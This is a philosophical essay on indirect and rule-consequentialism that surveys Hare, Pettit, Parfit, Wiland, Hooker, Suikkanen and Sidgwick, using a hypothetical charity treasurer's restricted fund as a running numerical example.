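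Williams thought consequentialism faced a grave problem because it might have to "usher itself from the scene" as a way of making decisions. Railton answers by imagining a demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and even to erase consequentialism from human memory. But this would not make consequentialism false, because whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether people should accept it.

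This is a fair reply, but no consequentialist could live by it for long. If the treasurer forgot why she adopted her rule, she could no longer tell when to change it.

### Hare's two levels

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought one person could hold both outlooks. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished an intuitive level, at which people apply the moral principles they grew up with, from a critical level, at which they work out what would be best for everyone affected. He described two imaginary extremes. The "archangel" knows everything, has no bias and thinks instantly, so he needs no principles. The "prole" cannot think critically and has to rely on principles simple enough to learn and apply quickly. Hare thought everyone partly resembles each of them, to a degree that changes over time.

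In Hare's theory, people need critical thinking to choose their principles, to resolve conflicts between them, and to judge cases so unusual that they doubt whether their principles fit. For example, if the treasurer learns that the donors' programme is using an unsafe medicine, her rule about the fund may conflict with her duty to protect patients, and she then has to decide by thinking about consequences.

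Unusual cases are more dangerous for the treasurer, because if she reconsiders her rule whenever a case seems unusual, she will reconsider it whenever she is strongly tempted. Hare recognised this danger. He gave no formula for when to think critically, because he thought it depended on how far people could trust their own powers of thought and character, which they could judge only if they knew themselves well. The treasurer's record suggests that she should do her critical thinking about restricted funds when she is not facing such a case, and preferably with other people.

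Williams objected that nobody can really hold both outlooks. At the intuitive level, breaking faith with the donors seems wrong in itself, and the thought of it makes the treasurer ashamed. At the critical level, her shame is a means of getting good results. Williams thought that if she believes this, the shame will start to look like a trick she is playing on herself, and that if she feels it fully, she will think the critical description leaves out why the act is wrong. Giving the critical outlook to an educated few and the intuitive one to everybody else would avoid the difficulty, but Williams disliked that solution even more and called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors.

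Hare replied that he did his own moral thinking in this way, so it must be possible. His report is strong evidence that one person can do it, and there are more ordinary cases. Many people feel horror at the idea of driving drunk, and knowing that the horror is useful because it prevents accidents doesn't weaken it. But Hare's report about himself doesn't settle whether such feelings would stay strong enough under temptation. A person who regards a rule as a device may be quicker to drop it when it seems not to be working.

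This is less of a danger for the treasurer than for someone who relies on a feeling that lying is wrong in itself. She follows the rule because people in her position misjudge diversions, and remembering that makes her less inclined to trust her own verdict. So she can keep the rule without forgetting the critical level, as long as she remembers what she learned there about herself.

### Benefits that calculation destroys

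Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan took the defence further in *Restrictive Consequentialism* (1986). Their argument can be put in six steps:

1. Consequentialism is a view about what justifies an act, and it leaves open how the agent should decide.
2. Some benefits disappear if the agent calculates before each act.
3. She might therefore act on habit or commitment and let calculation only supervise, stepping in when the habit seems to be leading to a worse result.
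4. Some benefits disappear even then, because she is still ready to step in.
5. To get those benefits, she has to restrict her calculation further and keep the commitment even when dropping it would do more good on that occasion.
6. She has a consequentialist reason to do this if the benefits are worth more than the opportunities she will miss.

Someone who calculates the value of every act loses, among other things, spontaneity. A man who worked out the value of each joke before making it would be poor company. He could instead joke freely and, if he noticed afterwards that he had hurt someone, resolve to be kinder. Security is harder to preserve. If a woman knows that her friend will keep her secrets only until telling them would do more good, she cannot rely on him, even if that occasion never comes and he always calculates correctly.

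Railton's counterfactual condition is a mild constraint on Juan, who would live differently if he came to think his marriage morally indefensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that kinds of relationship differ partly in the conditions under which a person would end them. They conclude that a consequentialist still faces the problem of alienation even if he never thinks about the general good while he is with his friends. Railton had already replied that any sensible commitment depends on something, and a friendship can be real even if it fades when one friend moves abroad.

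Protection from one's own bias is harder to classify. The treasurer certainly loses it if she calculates every time, because the bias distorts the calculation. Suppose instead that she normally follows the rule and reopens the question only when a case strikes her as exceptional. If this impression has her original error rates, and she then takes an independent second look that is just as accurate, she will make 81% of the justified diversions and 4% of the unjustified ones. In 1,000 cases she will gain 405 lives and lose 1,520, a net loss of 1,115 lives compared with always refusing. If the second look merely repeats the first, which is likely when the same person with the same favourite programme does both, the net loss will be 7,150 lives.

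So the treasurer loses much of her protection even if her calculation only supervises, but for a different reason from the woman with the secret. That woman would be insecure even if the supervision were perfectly impartial, because her friend would still be ready to tell. Impartial supervision would protect the treasurer completely, because it would stop every bad diversion. It would also allow the good ones, saving 500 more lives in 1,000 cases than always refusing.

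Someone in the treasurer's position who distrusts her own judgement is therefore justified in handing the supervision to somebody else, but she is justified in abolishing it only if nobody suitable is available. She needs a further reason to want a rule that nobody can reconsider. The donors might give her one if, like the woman with the secret, they would give only to a fund for which nobody could make such calculations.

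Pettit now argues that consequentialists should count some benefits of this kind among the results of the act itself. He distinguishes consequences that depend on the situation from consequences that depend on the disposition behind the act. A person who acts out of a friend's concern gives friendship, and a person who acts out of respect gives respect, but the same behaviour from another motive would give neither. If the treasurer leaves the money alone because she respects the donors, they receive respect that they would not get from a treasurer who merely found no better use for the money that year. This respect adds to the value of refusing, but it would take an extraordinary amount to outweigh ten lives, so it matters mostly when the other results are close.

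### Blameless wrongdoing

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called a theory indirectly self-defeating if trying to achieve its aims makes people achieve them less well. A theory is directly self-defeating if its aims are achieved less well even when people successfully do what it requires. Parfit thought that a moral theory should not be directly self-defeating, but that being only indirectly self-defeating need not be a fault. If trying to do the most good makes things worse, consequentialists can agree that people should try something else. *Indirect utilitarianism* (Wiland, 2017) describes a spectrum of alternatives, in which an agent can rely on rules of thumb, other motives or strict adherence to principles.

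People with the best dispositions will sometimes do the wrong thing because of them. Parfit's example is Clare, who could give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She benefits her child out of love, which is wrong by a consequentialist standard. But if it would be worse overall for parents to love their children less, she would also have been wrong to make herself love her child less. In that case, Parfit calls her act "blameless wrongdoing".

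Suppose the treasurer leaves the fund alone, and the ten people die whom diverting it would have saved. If actual consequences decide which acts are right, she did wrong. But if she had no better disposition open to her than always refusing, Parfit's description fits her. On her original figures, always refusing does much better than acting on her own verdicts, so she would have been wrong to become someone who diverted this fund and all the others that looked like it.

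The description fits less well if expected consequences determine whether an act is right. When the chance that her diversion is justified is really 19%, refusing has the higher expected value, so her refusal is right even if it turns out badly, and Parfit has no wrongdoing to excuse. Refusing would be wrong only if her evidence really favoured the diversion, for example because the two reliable reviewers had approved it. But then she could probably have had a better disposition, which allowed the diversions they approved. If she knew this and kept the absolute rule anyway, it is hard to call her blameless, unless she had a separate reason for the rule, such as the donor who would give only to someone firmly resolved.

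Railton mentions that a single exception might destroy the disposition it departs from, in which case the exception may not be right after all. Suppose the treasurer knows that this diversion will save ten lives, but also that once she has made it, she will judge every later case for herself. On her original figures, each later case loses an average of 7.15 lives. If she expects only one more temptation in her career, she should still divert the fund. If she expects two, the diversion loses an average of 14.3 lives to save ten, so refusing is the right act by an ordinary act-consequentialist standard. She can't use this argument where an exception would leave the disposition intact, as Railton assumes in Juan's case.

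Whether to blame the treasurer also depends on the consequences. If the trustees criticised her for every refusal that turned out to be mistaken, she and her successors would become readier to divert funds, which on these figures would do far more harm than good. Pettit thinks a consequentialist can call an act obligatory, in a strong sense, only if it does the most good and isn't so burdensome that we would be unwilling to blame someone for not doing it. Clare might not do wrong in this sense, because giving up a benefit to her own child is so hard. That reason wouldn't apply to the treasurer, who would find moving the money quite easy.

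Philosophers disagree about whether Parfit was right to be so relaxed. Eric Wiland resists his view in *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008). Fullhart, in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues against the common assumption that we should reject a theory just because it is self-defeating. The treasurer can leave this dispute open for most purposes, because she wants to know whether she can find a better way to decide. Wiland also argues against that possibility.

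### Choosing a method is also a choice

Consequentialists who recommend indirect methods usually assume that an agent can adopt the habits of non-consequentialists. Wiland (2010), in *The Limits of Maximization*, denies that she can do so straightforwardly. Choosing acts directly fails because the act that seems to have the best consequences often does not. But if she instead chooses the decision procedure that seems to have the best consequences, she is choosing procedures the same way she used to choose acts. She may lack information about how each procedure would work, and she may favour the one that gives her the answer she wants. Using a procedure for choosing procedures only repeats the problem. Wiland concludes that consequentialism is self-defeating after all.

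A treasurer who wants to divert the fund could adopt the procedure "do what two independent reviewers advise" and then choose two admirers of her favourite programme. She would believe she had solved the problem of bias, but her bias would now affect the decision through her choice of reviewers.

Wiland's argument is weaker if the two choices are not equally hard. To judge one diversion well, the treasurer needs accurate facts about the two programmes, and on her original stakes she needs to be at least 80% sure. To choose between always refusing and judging each case, she needs to know only whether more than about 47% of tempting diversions are justified, assuming her error rates are right. A rough estimate may be enough, and other charities' experience can help her make it.

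A mistake about the procedure does more damage, because she repeats it in every case. Suppose she isn't sure whether 5% or 60% of tempting diversions are justified. If 5% are, always refusing saves 7,150 more lives in 1,000 cases than judging each one, and if 60% are, it saves 2,200 fewer. She should still refuse every time unless she is more than about 76% confident that the figure is 60%. Her estimate can therefore be quite wrong without changing which procedure she should choose, although this would change if the possible gains were much larger.

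The treasurer can also choose the procedure when nothing depends on it that week. She can still make mistakes, but Wiland needs more than the claim that people can err at both levels. His conclusion applies to her only if her errors about procedures cancel what she gains by using one, and her figures suggest that they don't.

Wiland is more convincing when he denies that she can simply borrow other people's procedures. A treasurer who thinks diversion wrong in itself has no reason to ask each year whether her rule is still worth keeping, but the consequentialist does, because she accepts the rule only for its results. Her judgement could be biased at each review, so the rule protects her a little less than it protects the treasurer. She can reduce the difference by fixing the date of the review in advance and letting someone else collect the evidence.

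The usual defence holds that consequentialists should decide in whatever way has the best results. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, suggests that this may have a far more radical implication than its supporters notice, namely that consequentialists should give up calculation altogether. That would go too far for the treasurer, because she has evidence that she misjudges one sort of diversion when she is tempted by it, but no evidence that she can't compare the prices of two vaccines.

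### When a good policy leads to a wrong act

Global consequentialism is the view that we should judge acts, rules, motives, decision procedures and everything else directly by their consequences. Pettit and Michael Smith set it out under that name in 2000, but parts of it are much older. Adams's *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976) quotes Jeremy Bentham's statement that motives are good or bad "only on account of their effects". Global consequentialism can imply both that the treasurer ought to have a policy of always refusing and that she ought to divert this particular fund. She can't do both if having the policy means she will refuse.

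Several philosophers have treated this as a paradox. In *Utilitarianism and the Life of Virtue* (1992), Roger Crisp proposed judging a person's whole way of living instead of her separate acts. Gerald Lang (2004) argued that utilitarians who judge acts by their actual results, but let people decide in other ways, risk making inconsistent claims about which acts are right. In *Can Consequentialism Cover Everything?* (2003), Bart Streumer concluded that consequentialism can apply only to things that are part of a combination an agent can bring about.

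Streumer's point is easiest to see if we list the treasurer's possible policies and what each would lead her to do when an exception is justified.

| Policy | What she does in this case | Lives saved in 1,000 cases, compared with always refusing | Can she bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | Leaves the fund alone | 0 | Yes |
| Judge each case herself | Probably diverts it | −7,150 | Yes |
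| Divert only when it is truly justified | Diverts it | +500 | Only if she has a perfect way to recognise such cases |

Refusing is the best policy she can adopt by herself, but diverting the fund is the best act in this case. The only policy that combines the two is one she can't follow. If we judge only the combinations of policy and act that she can bring about, refusing is best and the paradox disappears. But we then also lose the judgement that she ought to have saved the ten, which an act-consequentialist will be reluctant to give up.

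Railton counts an act as available when the agent would succeed if she tried, and the treasurer would certainly succeed if she tried to move the money. He therefore has to say that moving it is right, even though nobody with the best disposition open to the treasurer would try.

Pettit discusses a similar case, in which someone who is bad at finishing reviews has to decide whether to review an important book. It would be best to accept and write the review, but given his record, he may have to treat his future self like another person and decline. Pettit thinks the answer depends on how much control the reviewer realistically has over what he will do later. The treasurer is in the same position when she adopts her rule, except that she expects her later self to be too willing rather than too lazy.

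Defenders of global consequentialism mostly accept both judgements and deny that they conflict. Julia Driver, in *Consequentialism* (2012), sees no contradiction in approving of someone's character while disapproving of what she did, and thinks mixed reactions are appropriate in such cases. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick's view that whether an act is right is a separate question from whether we should praise or blame someone for it. Ord, who defended global consequentialism in his doctoral thesis, *Beyond Action* (2009), also assesses acts, motives and decision procedures separately.

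These replies remove the logical problem. Adopting a policy in January and leaving the fund alone in June are different choices with different alternatives, so the treasurer can call one right and the other wrong without contradiction. The practical problem remains. In June she may believe that the policy is the best one and that keeping to it now is wrong, and these two judgements do not settle which of them she should act on when she decides what to do with the money.

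McElwee (2019), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, doubts that consequentialists should extend their theory so far. He thinks judgements about the right rules or motives are most plausible as claims about what people have reason to do. "She ought to have a fixed refusal" would then mean that the treasurer has reason to take steps such as writing the policy down and giving a colleague a veto over transfers. McElwee argues that other ethical ideas concern what there is reason to feel, and that a consequentialist account of these is implausible. If blame is one of them, the treasurer may not be blameless even if blaming her would have bad results.

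On McElwee's reading, she does best to take steps in January that change her options in June. If a colleague can veto the transfer, she can no longer divert the fund alone, so she may do nothing wrong by leaving it where it is, even when diverting it would have been justified. If she relies only on her own resolution, she can still move the money, and an act-consequentialist has to admit that keeping the resolution will sometimes be wrong. Someone who finds that unacceptable would have to let the rules themselves determine which acts are right.

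## Making rules the standard of right and wrong

Rule-consequentialists judge rules by their consequences, and then judge acts by whether they follow those rules. George Berkeley, perhaps the first to hold this view, wrote in 1712 that people should frame moral rules for the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

Suppose the treasurer secretly diverts the fund and saves ten people. If an act's actual results determine whether it is right, she acted rightly. A rule-consequentialist asks instead which rules about restricted funds would have the best consequences if people in general accepted them. If those rules forbid secret diversions, she acted wrongly even though she saved ten people, because the consequences of her own act are not part of the test.

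The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-consequentialism distinguishes full from partial versions. Full rule-consequentialists use rules to settle which acts are wrong, how to make decisions and when to blame people. The most common partial version is indirect consequentialism. The treasurer has relied on it so far because she has evidence that she makes mistakes. It is less clear that this evidence gives her any reason to become a full rule-consequentialist.

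### Hooker's version of the theory

Brad Hooker has given the theory its most influential recent form. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he says that wrong acts are those that break the code of rules that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. He measures value by well-being, with some extra weight for the worst off. People who have internalised a rule are disposed to follow it, to feel guilty if they break it and to blame others who do.

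Earlier rule-consequentialists asked what would happen if people complied with a rule. Hooker asks what would happen if people internalised it, which includes effects beyond those of compliance. For example, donors may feel more at ease simply because they know how treasurers think, and people who had learned to be completely impartial might care only weakly about everyone.

He refers to an overwhelming majority because a code designed for universal acceptance would leave out rules that real societies need. If every treasurer accepted the rule on restricted funds and always kept it, a rule about punishing offenders would do no good but would still take some effort to teach, so the best code would omit it. The encyclopedia entry suggests 90% as a defensible level of acceptance but notes that any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. Holly Smith has pointed out that the results also depend on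 what the other 10% believe.

People who have already learned a bad code are hard to re-educate. Hooker does not want a sexist code to gain an advantage from this, so he compares how hard it would be to teach each code to new generations, who have not yet learned any. He uses expected value because he thinks wrongness is closely tied to blame, and it would be ridiculous to blame people for not following rules whose benefits they couldn't have foreseen. If two codes have the same expected value, he prefers the one closer to conventional morality, because changes to a moral code often have unexpected effects, which usually seem to be bad.

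According to a review of Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a code's expected value includes all the costs of getting people to internalise it, and these costs can determine which code is best. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, a simple code is worth n once people accept it, and a more complicated and demanding one is worth n + 5. Teaching the simple code costs 1 and teaching the other costs 7. The simple code is therefore better, with a net value of n − 1 compared with n − 2, even though people who had already mastered the complicated one would be better off with it.

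### Whose mistakes count

On this theory, a rule's merit depends on how people in general would behave if they had learned it, given their usual biases and limited patience, so the treasurer's own error rate hardly matters.

A colleague might recognise 90% of justified diversions, as the treasurer does, but wrongly approve only 1% of unjustified ones, compared with the treasurer's 20%. In 1,000 cases, 50 of them justified, her judgement would save 450 lives and lose 380, so she would save 70 more lives than by always refusing. An act-consequentialist would tell her to judge for herself. Under Hooker's theory, her diversions are as wrong as anyone else's if the best code forbids them, because that code has to suit people with worse judgement. Some rule-consequentialists allow different rules for small groups or even individuals. That might permit the colleague's diversions, but people who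 wrongly believed they had her judgement would claim the same permission.

So a rule-consequentialist can condemn a secret diversion even if the person who made it had no reason to distrust herself. Human error still affects the result, mostly because people are tempted to apply exceptions where they do not belong.

### The collapse objection

Critics have long argued that rule-consequentialism collapses into act-consequentialism, an objection often associated with David Lyons's *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). The rule "do not divert restricted funds" can illustrate the objection.

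Sometimes all the donors agree to a change, so the rule would do better with the exception "unless the donors consent". It would also do better with exceptions for getting blankets to the villagers they were meant for after a flood has made them flee, for an epidemic when no other money is available, and for a treasurer who really can save ten people by breaking the rule. Whenever keeping the rule would do less good than breaking it, another exception would prevent the loss. Rule-consequentialists want the rules with the best consequences, so they seem to have to accept every exception. The final rule then permits a diversion whenever it would do more good, which is what act-consequentialists already believe.

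A shorter version of the objection reaches this conclusion by claiming that the best code would contain only one rule, "maximise the good".

Both versions assume that people would apply the rule correctly. The table shows how much this assumption matters, using the treasurer's original figures. For the second rule, suppose that ten of the 50 justified diversions would occur during an epidemic. Suppose also that treasurers recognise nine of these but wrongly apply the exception to three of the 950 unjustified diversions.

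| Rule | Lives saved in 1,000 cases if treasurers apply it perfectly | Lives saved if they make these mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Never divert a restricted fund | 0 | 0 |
| Never divert one except in an epidemic | 100 | −30 |
| Never divert one except when this would do more good | 500 | −7,150 |

If treasurers never made mistakes, each exception would be an improvement. But Hooker chooses rules by what happens when people accept them, including what happens when people misuse them. A rule with a long list of exceptions gives tempted people many chances to convince themselves that one applies. Other people know this, so they are less confident that their property is safe. Anyone teaching a whole generation could also teach only so many exceptions with reasonable effort.

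This is a good reply, but it defends simple rules rather than absolute ones. The best code would include an exception that was easy to teach and hard to abuse, such as "unless the donors consent in writing", and might also allow a diversion approved by two independent reviewers. Rule-consequentialism would then support much the same policy that already seemed best for the treasurer, a narrow refusal with a few listed exceptions. It would still forbid any justified diversion that these exceptions did not cover.

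Woodard (2008), in a paper that criticises rule-consequentialism on other grounds, says that Hooker has decisively answered the charge that the theory either collapses or is incoherent. He seems to be right about collapse.

### The incoherence objection

The incoherence objection concerns the justified diversions that the best code still forbids. If rules matter only because of the good they do, it seems arbitrary to follow one when breaking it would do more good. Bernard Williams wrote that once someone sees that breaking the rule would do more good, it would surely be "pure irrationality" not to break it. Card's *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* (2007) gives the example of a judge who could prevent a riot by convicting an innocent person. A rule against convicting the innocent has excellent effects in general, but here the judge could do more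 good by breaking it.

Hooker replies that the objection assumes rule-consequentialists have an overriding commitment to maximising the good, and he denies that they need one. Their theory consists only of the claims that we should select rules by their consequences and that the selected rules determine which acts are wrong.

People who accept rule-consequentialism do not need to aim at doing the most good. Hooker describes Sue, who wants above all to act in ways she can defend impartially. She thinks she can do this by following impartially justified rules, and that rule-consequentialism gives the best account of which rules those are. She can therefore follow such a rule without acting against her own aim, even when breaking it would do more good.

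Sue needs a reason to accept rule-consequentialism other than the good that would come of accepting it. Hooker's reason is that the theory fits our firmest moral convictions better than its rivals do and offers an impartial justification for them. For example, most people think it is wrong to murder someone even if the murder would produce slightly more good than any other act. Maximising act-consequentialism implies that this murder would not be wrong. Under rule-consequentialism it can still be wrong, because a code that forbids murder has much better consequences than one that doesn't.

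Some critics accept that this reply answers the original charge. Wiland's *The Incoherence Objection in Moral Theory* (2010) sets out a general form of the objection against people who value rules only for the utility of general compliance with them, and explicitly excludes Hooker's version of the theory. Law (1999) agrees that a rule-consequentialist can avoid the dilemma by giving up the overriding aim, but thinks that the theory then becomes hard to justify and that people have less reason to act on it. He argues that Hooker cannot solve this problem by appealing to the fit between the theory and our convictions.

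The encyclopedia entry cites several works, including Arneson's *Sophisticated rule consequentialism* (2005), for the complaint that the theory makes the justification of rules depend on the wrong facts. The treasurer's case shows why someone might think so. Whether she may save these ten people depends partly on how hard it would be to teach everyone else an exception, which seems to have little to do with the ten. Hooker could say that this difficulty matters because people share morality and have to teach it, but someone who cares only about outcomes may not find that enough.

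Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, develops a version that does not depend on anybody's aims. It can be put in four steps:

1. Rule-consequentialists choose the rules whose acceptance would produce the most good, which suggests that it is better to have more of this good.
2. If something is good, we usually have a moral reason to bring it about, and a stronger reason to bring about more of it.
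3. So if breaking a rule would do more good than keeping it, we seem to have more moral reason to break it.
4. Rule-consequentialists nevertheless say that we should keep it.

Rajczi does not think this proves the theory inconsistent. A rule-consequentialist could reject the second step, or say that other moral reasons outweigh the good in question. But then it is hard to explain why there is decisive reason to follow the rules that would maximise the good. If the explanation is that everyone could rationally will these rules as universal laws, the theory's foundation is Kantian, not consequentialist. If the explanation is that people are valuable, we may have reasons to help them and not to harm them, but it does not follow that the right rules are the ones that would maximise the good.

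The remaining option is to say that if an act accords with the best code, that is simply a decisive moral reason to do it. This is consistent, but it leaves the reason unexplained. Smart compared such reasoning to picking someone to play for Australia because all his brothers had been picked. Rajczi concludes that this lack of explanation counts against rule-consequentialism without refuting it, and that we should weigh it against the weaknesses of other theories. That seems fair for someone who, like Sue, has not yet decided what morality is fundamentally about.

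### Why Sue's answer does not help the treasurer

The treasurer had already accepted the first two steps of Rajczi's argument when she considered adopting a rule. She considered it because she wanted the best outcomes and thought her own verdicts would produce worse ones. The encyclopedia entry concedes that Hooker's defence is less convincing for someone whose argument starts from a commitment to judging things by their consequences, because that commitment is very close to an overriding aim of maximising the good.

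To make rules the standard, she would have to argue that because people make mistakes, they do more good by following rules, and that the rules must therefore determine which acts are right. Law rejects this kind of argument because it confuses a standard of rightness with a decision procedure, and *Objections to Rule Consequentialism* (2022) makes the same criticism. Hooker himself admits that the moral theory with the best effects when people accept it might not be the correct one.

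A forager who cannot tell mushrooms apart should treat every unfamiliar one as poisonous. Her mistakes are a good reason for this policy, but they are not evidence that a harmless mushroom is poisonous. The treasurer's mistakes likewise give her a good reason to refuse all secret diversions of funds, but they don't show that a justified diversion would be wrong.

She could try to become more like Sue. If Hooker's appeal to moral convictions persuaded her, she could consistently accept his theory, but she would have given up the aim that made her want a rule. If she instead adopted Sue's outlook because people who have it make fewer bad diversions, she would still be trying to do the most good, and she would face the objection again as soon as she had good evidence that breaking the rule would do more good.

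The treasurer could also adopt John Stuart Mill's view that we call an act wrong only if we think that whoever does it ought to be punished, at least by their own conscience. She could then call every secret diversion wrong, meaning that under the rules with the best effects, people would blame anyone who made one. She could still think that a few of these diversions were the acts that people had most reason to do. This position is coherent, and it may help trustees decide how to treat offenders. But it does not tell her what to do when she has good evidence that a forbidden diversion would save ten people.

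Such cases may be very rare. On her corrected figures, leaving the fund alone usually has the higher expected value, so act- and rule-consequentialists would give her the same advice. If reliable reviewers supported a diversion, the best code might well permit it. Act- and rule-consequentialists would disagree only when the evidence for a diversion was good but no exception covering it would be safe to teach.

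### Preventing disaster

Critics also say that rule-consequentialists would follow rules even when the result was obviously disastrous. Hooker replies with an example in which a person can reach a nuclear power plant in time to prevent a disaster only by taking someone else's car without permission. He thinks the best code would allow this, because it would include a rule to break other rules when necessary to prevent disaster. This exception does not turn the theory into act-consequentialism, because it applies only when much more is at stake than a slightly better outcome.

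What counts as a disaster depends on the rule. Woodard (2022) explains in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* that Hooker thinks a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise. Justifying theft requires a larger one, and justifying serious injury to an innocent person requires a much larger one. Woollard (2022) writes in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* that Hooker even accepts that a single death can count as a disaster when the rule is that soldiers must not desert their posts.

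This makes the treasurer's case less clear. If one death can justify breaking a rule that serious, ten deaths might justify breaking the rule about restricted funds, and rule-consequentialism would then permit the diversion.

A rule-consequentialist has two ways to resist this conclusion. First, the exception applies only when breaking the rule is necessary, and the treasurer could usually ask the donors or the trustees first, whereas the driver has no time to find the car's owner. Second, people have to learn when the exception applies, and they will misapply it. If treasurers divert funds whenever they believe they can save ten people, they will lose far more lives than they save. On the original error rates, diversions do more good than harm only when a success would save at least 169 lives. These figures suggest that the best code would set the threshold well above ten, in which case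 the diversion is still wrong.

Even a high threshold could allow too much, because money could almost always help to prevent a disaster somewhere in the world. Hooker accepts that the starvation of innocent people counts as a disaster, so he limits how much people must give up to help strangers. Woollard instead distinguishes regular contributions to ongoing needs from the larger sacrifices people should make in a crisis that involves them personally, for example because nobody else can save the victim. Both are discussing how much people must give up, not when they may break rules, but a distinction like Woollard's could stop treasurers from using world hunger as a permanent excuse to divert restricted funds.

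#### Does the threshold have to be exact?

Leonard Kahn raised a problem about where disasters begin. In his example, which Woollard discusses, a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. He should also lie if the number is one smaller, and we can keep subtracting people one at a time. If the exception to the rules covers only disasters, the number must at some point become too small for the exception to apply. Arneson has asked why we should follow the rules when that leads to a near disaster, if it is irrational to follow them when that leads to a disaster.

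Kahn answers that the boundary is exact. A situation counts as a disaster if allowing everyone to break the rule in such situations would have better consequences than not allowing it. Woollard thinks this definition seems exact only because it leaves out the burdens of getting people to internalise the rule. People would find it very hard to learn that torturing n people is a disaster but torturing n − 1 is not, since the cases are so similar. She therefore expects the best code to leave the boundary vague, and she regards this as a strength of the theory because some moral cases are hard. In such a case it may be inappropriate to blame a person who breaks the rule, although that person should feel some regret. Woollard also thinks that one Londoner would be enough to justify the lie, so a better version of the puzzle would involve a more serious act, such as cutting off Harriet's finger.

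She allows that an arbitrary boundary can be useful where many people face the same choice. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour helps drivers avoid dangerous speeds and makes penalties fairer. Few people meet torturing demons, but many treasurers manage restricted funds, so a threshold set at a fixed number of lives could be useful to them. But drivers can read their speed from a dial, while a treasurer has to estimate how many lives she would save. If the threshold were 200 and she had estimated 180, she might look for a way to add another 20. An exact threshold would therefore work much better if somebody else made the estimate.

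Woodard gives a better answer to Arneson's question. He imagines a series of cases in which someone can prevent harm only by breaking a promise to celebrate a friend's birthday. The harm grows from trivial to disastrous, but in every case there is a reason to prevent it and a reason to keep the promise. The rule about disasters marks the point at which the reason to prevent harm outweighs the reason to keep the promise, so in a near disaster the reason to prevent harm is almost strong enough. On this view, the ten lives are still a reason to divert the fund even if the treasurer ought to refuse.

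This does not explain why the reason to keep a promise should ever outweigh a greater good, which is the problem Rajczi raised. Woodard thinks act-consequentialists have the more compelling general account of reasons, because they say every reason is a reason to make the world better. He thinks rule-consequentialists better explain moral constraints, which make some acts wrong even when those acts would improve the outcome. Someone who wants to explain constraints may therefore prefer rule-consequentialism. The treasurer wants a rule only to prevent her mistakes, so this advantage gives her little reason to change her standard.

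### A hybrid of act- and rule-consequentialism

Jussi Suikkanen has recently tried to avoid both rule worship and incoherence by combining the two theories. He uses two rankings of outcomes. The first, which an impartial observer would use to choose the best moral code, is the same for everybody and depends on things like well-being. The second ranks outcomes from the position of the person who has to act. It depends on everything the first does, and also on whether she acts in order to follow a principle of the best code, which is good relative to her provided she shows a virtue by doing so.

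A character trait counts as a virtue only if it has good effects in a society where other people are virtuous too and is also desirable in the world as it is. The right act is the one that produces the most value on the agent's own ranking. Suikkanen's theory therefore has the structure of act-consequentialism, but the best code affects how good an outcome is for each agent.

Suikkanen's theory has plausible implications in some difficult cases. Suppose ten people have fallen off a ship, and ten people on deck could save them all by throwing one lifejacket each. A code designed for general acceptance might require only one throw from each person. If the other nine do nothing, Suikkanen's theory implies that the tenth should keep throwing, because the extra lives matter more than the value of doing only a fair share. The theory can also imply that a surgeon must not kill one healthy orphan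 and use the organs to save five patients, if not killing the orphan has enough value relative to the surgeon.

Whether the treasurer should divert the donations depends on how much value keeping faith with the donors has relative to her. If reliable reviewers approve a diversion with an expected gain of 2.5 lives, she should refuse only if keeping faith is worth more than that. If it is worth 50 lives, she should also refuse a diversion that would certainly save ten people, but not one that would certainly save 1,000. Suikkanen can therefore explain why someone should break a rule to prevent a large enough disaster without adding a separate rule for disasters.

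He does not say how large this value should be. He accepts that his theory would be practically the same as act-consequentialism if virtuous acts added very little value, and practically the same as rule-consequentialism if they added a great deal. He proposes to find the right amount by comparing the theory's implications with our moral convictions, and points out that Hooker also leaves some of his values unspecified.

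Theories of this kind also have to give special weight to the agent's own wrongdoing. Woodard finds it highly implausible that, as far as a person's reasons are concerned, her breaking a promise is worse than someone else's breaking one of the same kind. Suppose the treasurer could prevent two diversions at other charities by making one herself, and each would be equally harmful. If she counts only the results, she should do it, but under Suikkanen's theory she might have to refuse because the diversion would be hers.

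The theory is coherent, and it may suit someone who already believes that her own trustworthiness matters apart from its results, but the treasurer does not believe this. Her record also would not help her decide how many lives keeping faith with the donors was worth, because it would have the same value for a treasurer who never made a mistake.

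## Keeping and revising the rule in practice

The treasurer is now tempted to break her rule by secretly diverting a particular fund. If nobody ever finds out, no donor will leave and no other treasurer will copy her, so secrecy seems to remove much of the harm that the rule prevents.

### Exceptions that depend on secrecy

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, separates two kinds of exception. One kind amounts to a more complicated rule, which the person making the exception should be glad for everyone to follow. For example, a voter may think it right to lie when asked how he voted in a secret ballot, because the questioner has no business knowing and because general distrust of such answers helps keep the ballot secret. These reasons apply equally to every other voter.

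Other people make an exception that they would not want everyone to make, because they think it does good only if it stays rare. Sidgwick does not dismiss this reasoning. A single traveller can safely cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. Nobody blames a person for staying celibate, although humanity would die out if everyone did. Celibacy stays rare because most people want to marry, whatever they think of celibacy. Honesty, however, depends partly on the belief that lying is wrong, and Sidgwick expects it to decay once people agree that anyone may lie when they like. The treasurer's diversion resembles lying in this respect, because she relies on other treasurers to keep a rule that she could not openly defend breaking.

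Sidgwick concluded that an act may be right if the agent can reasonably expect to keep it secret, even though it would be wrong to do it openly or recommend it to anyone. He called this conclusion paradoxical and thought it better that people not hear of it, because they already like to hide their wrongdoing and public disapproval cannot restrain acts that nobody knows about.

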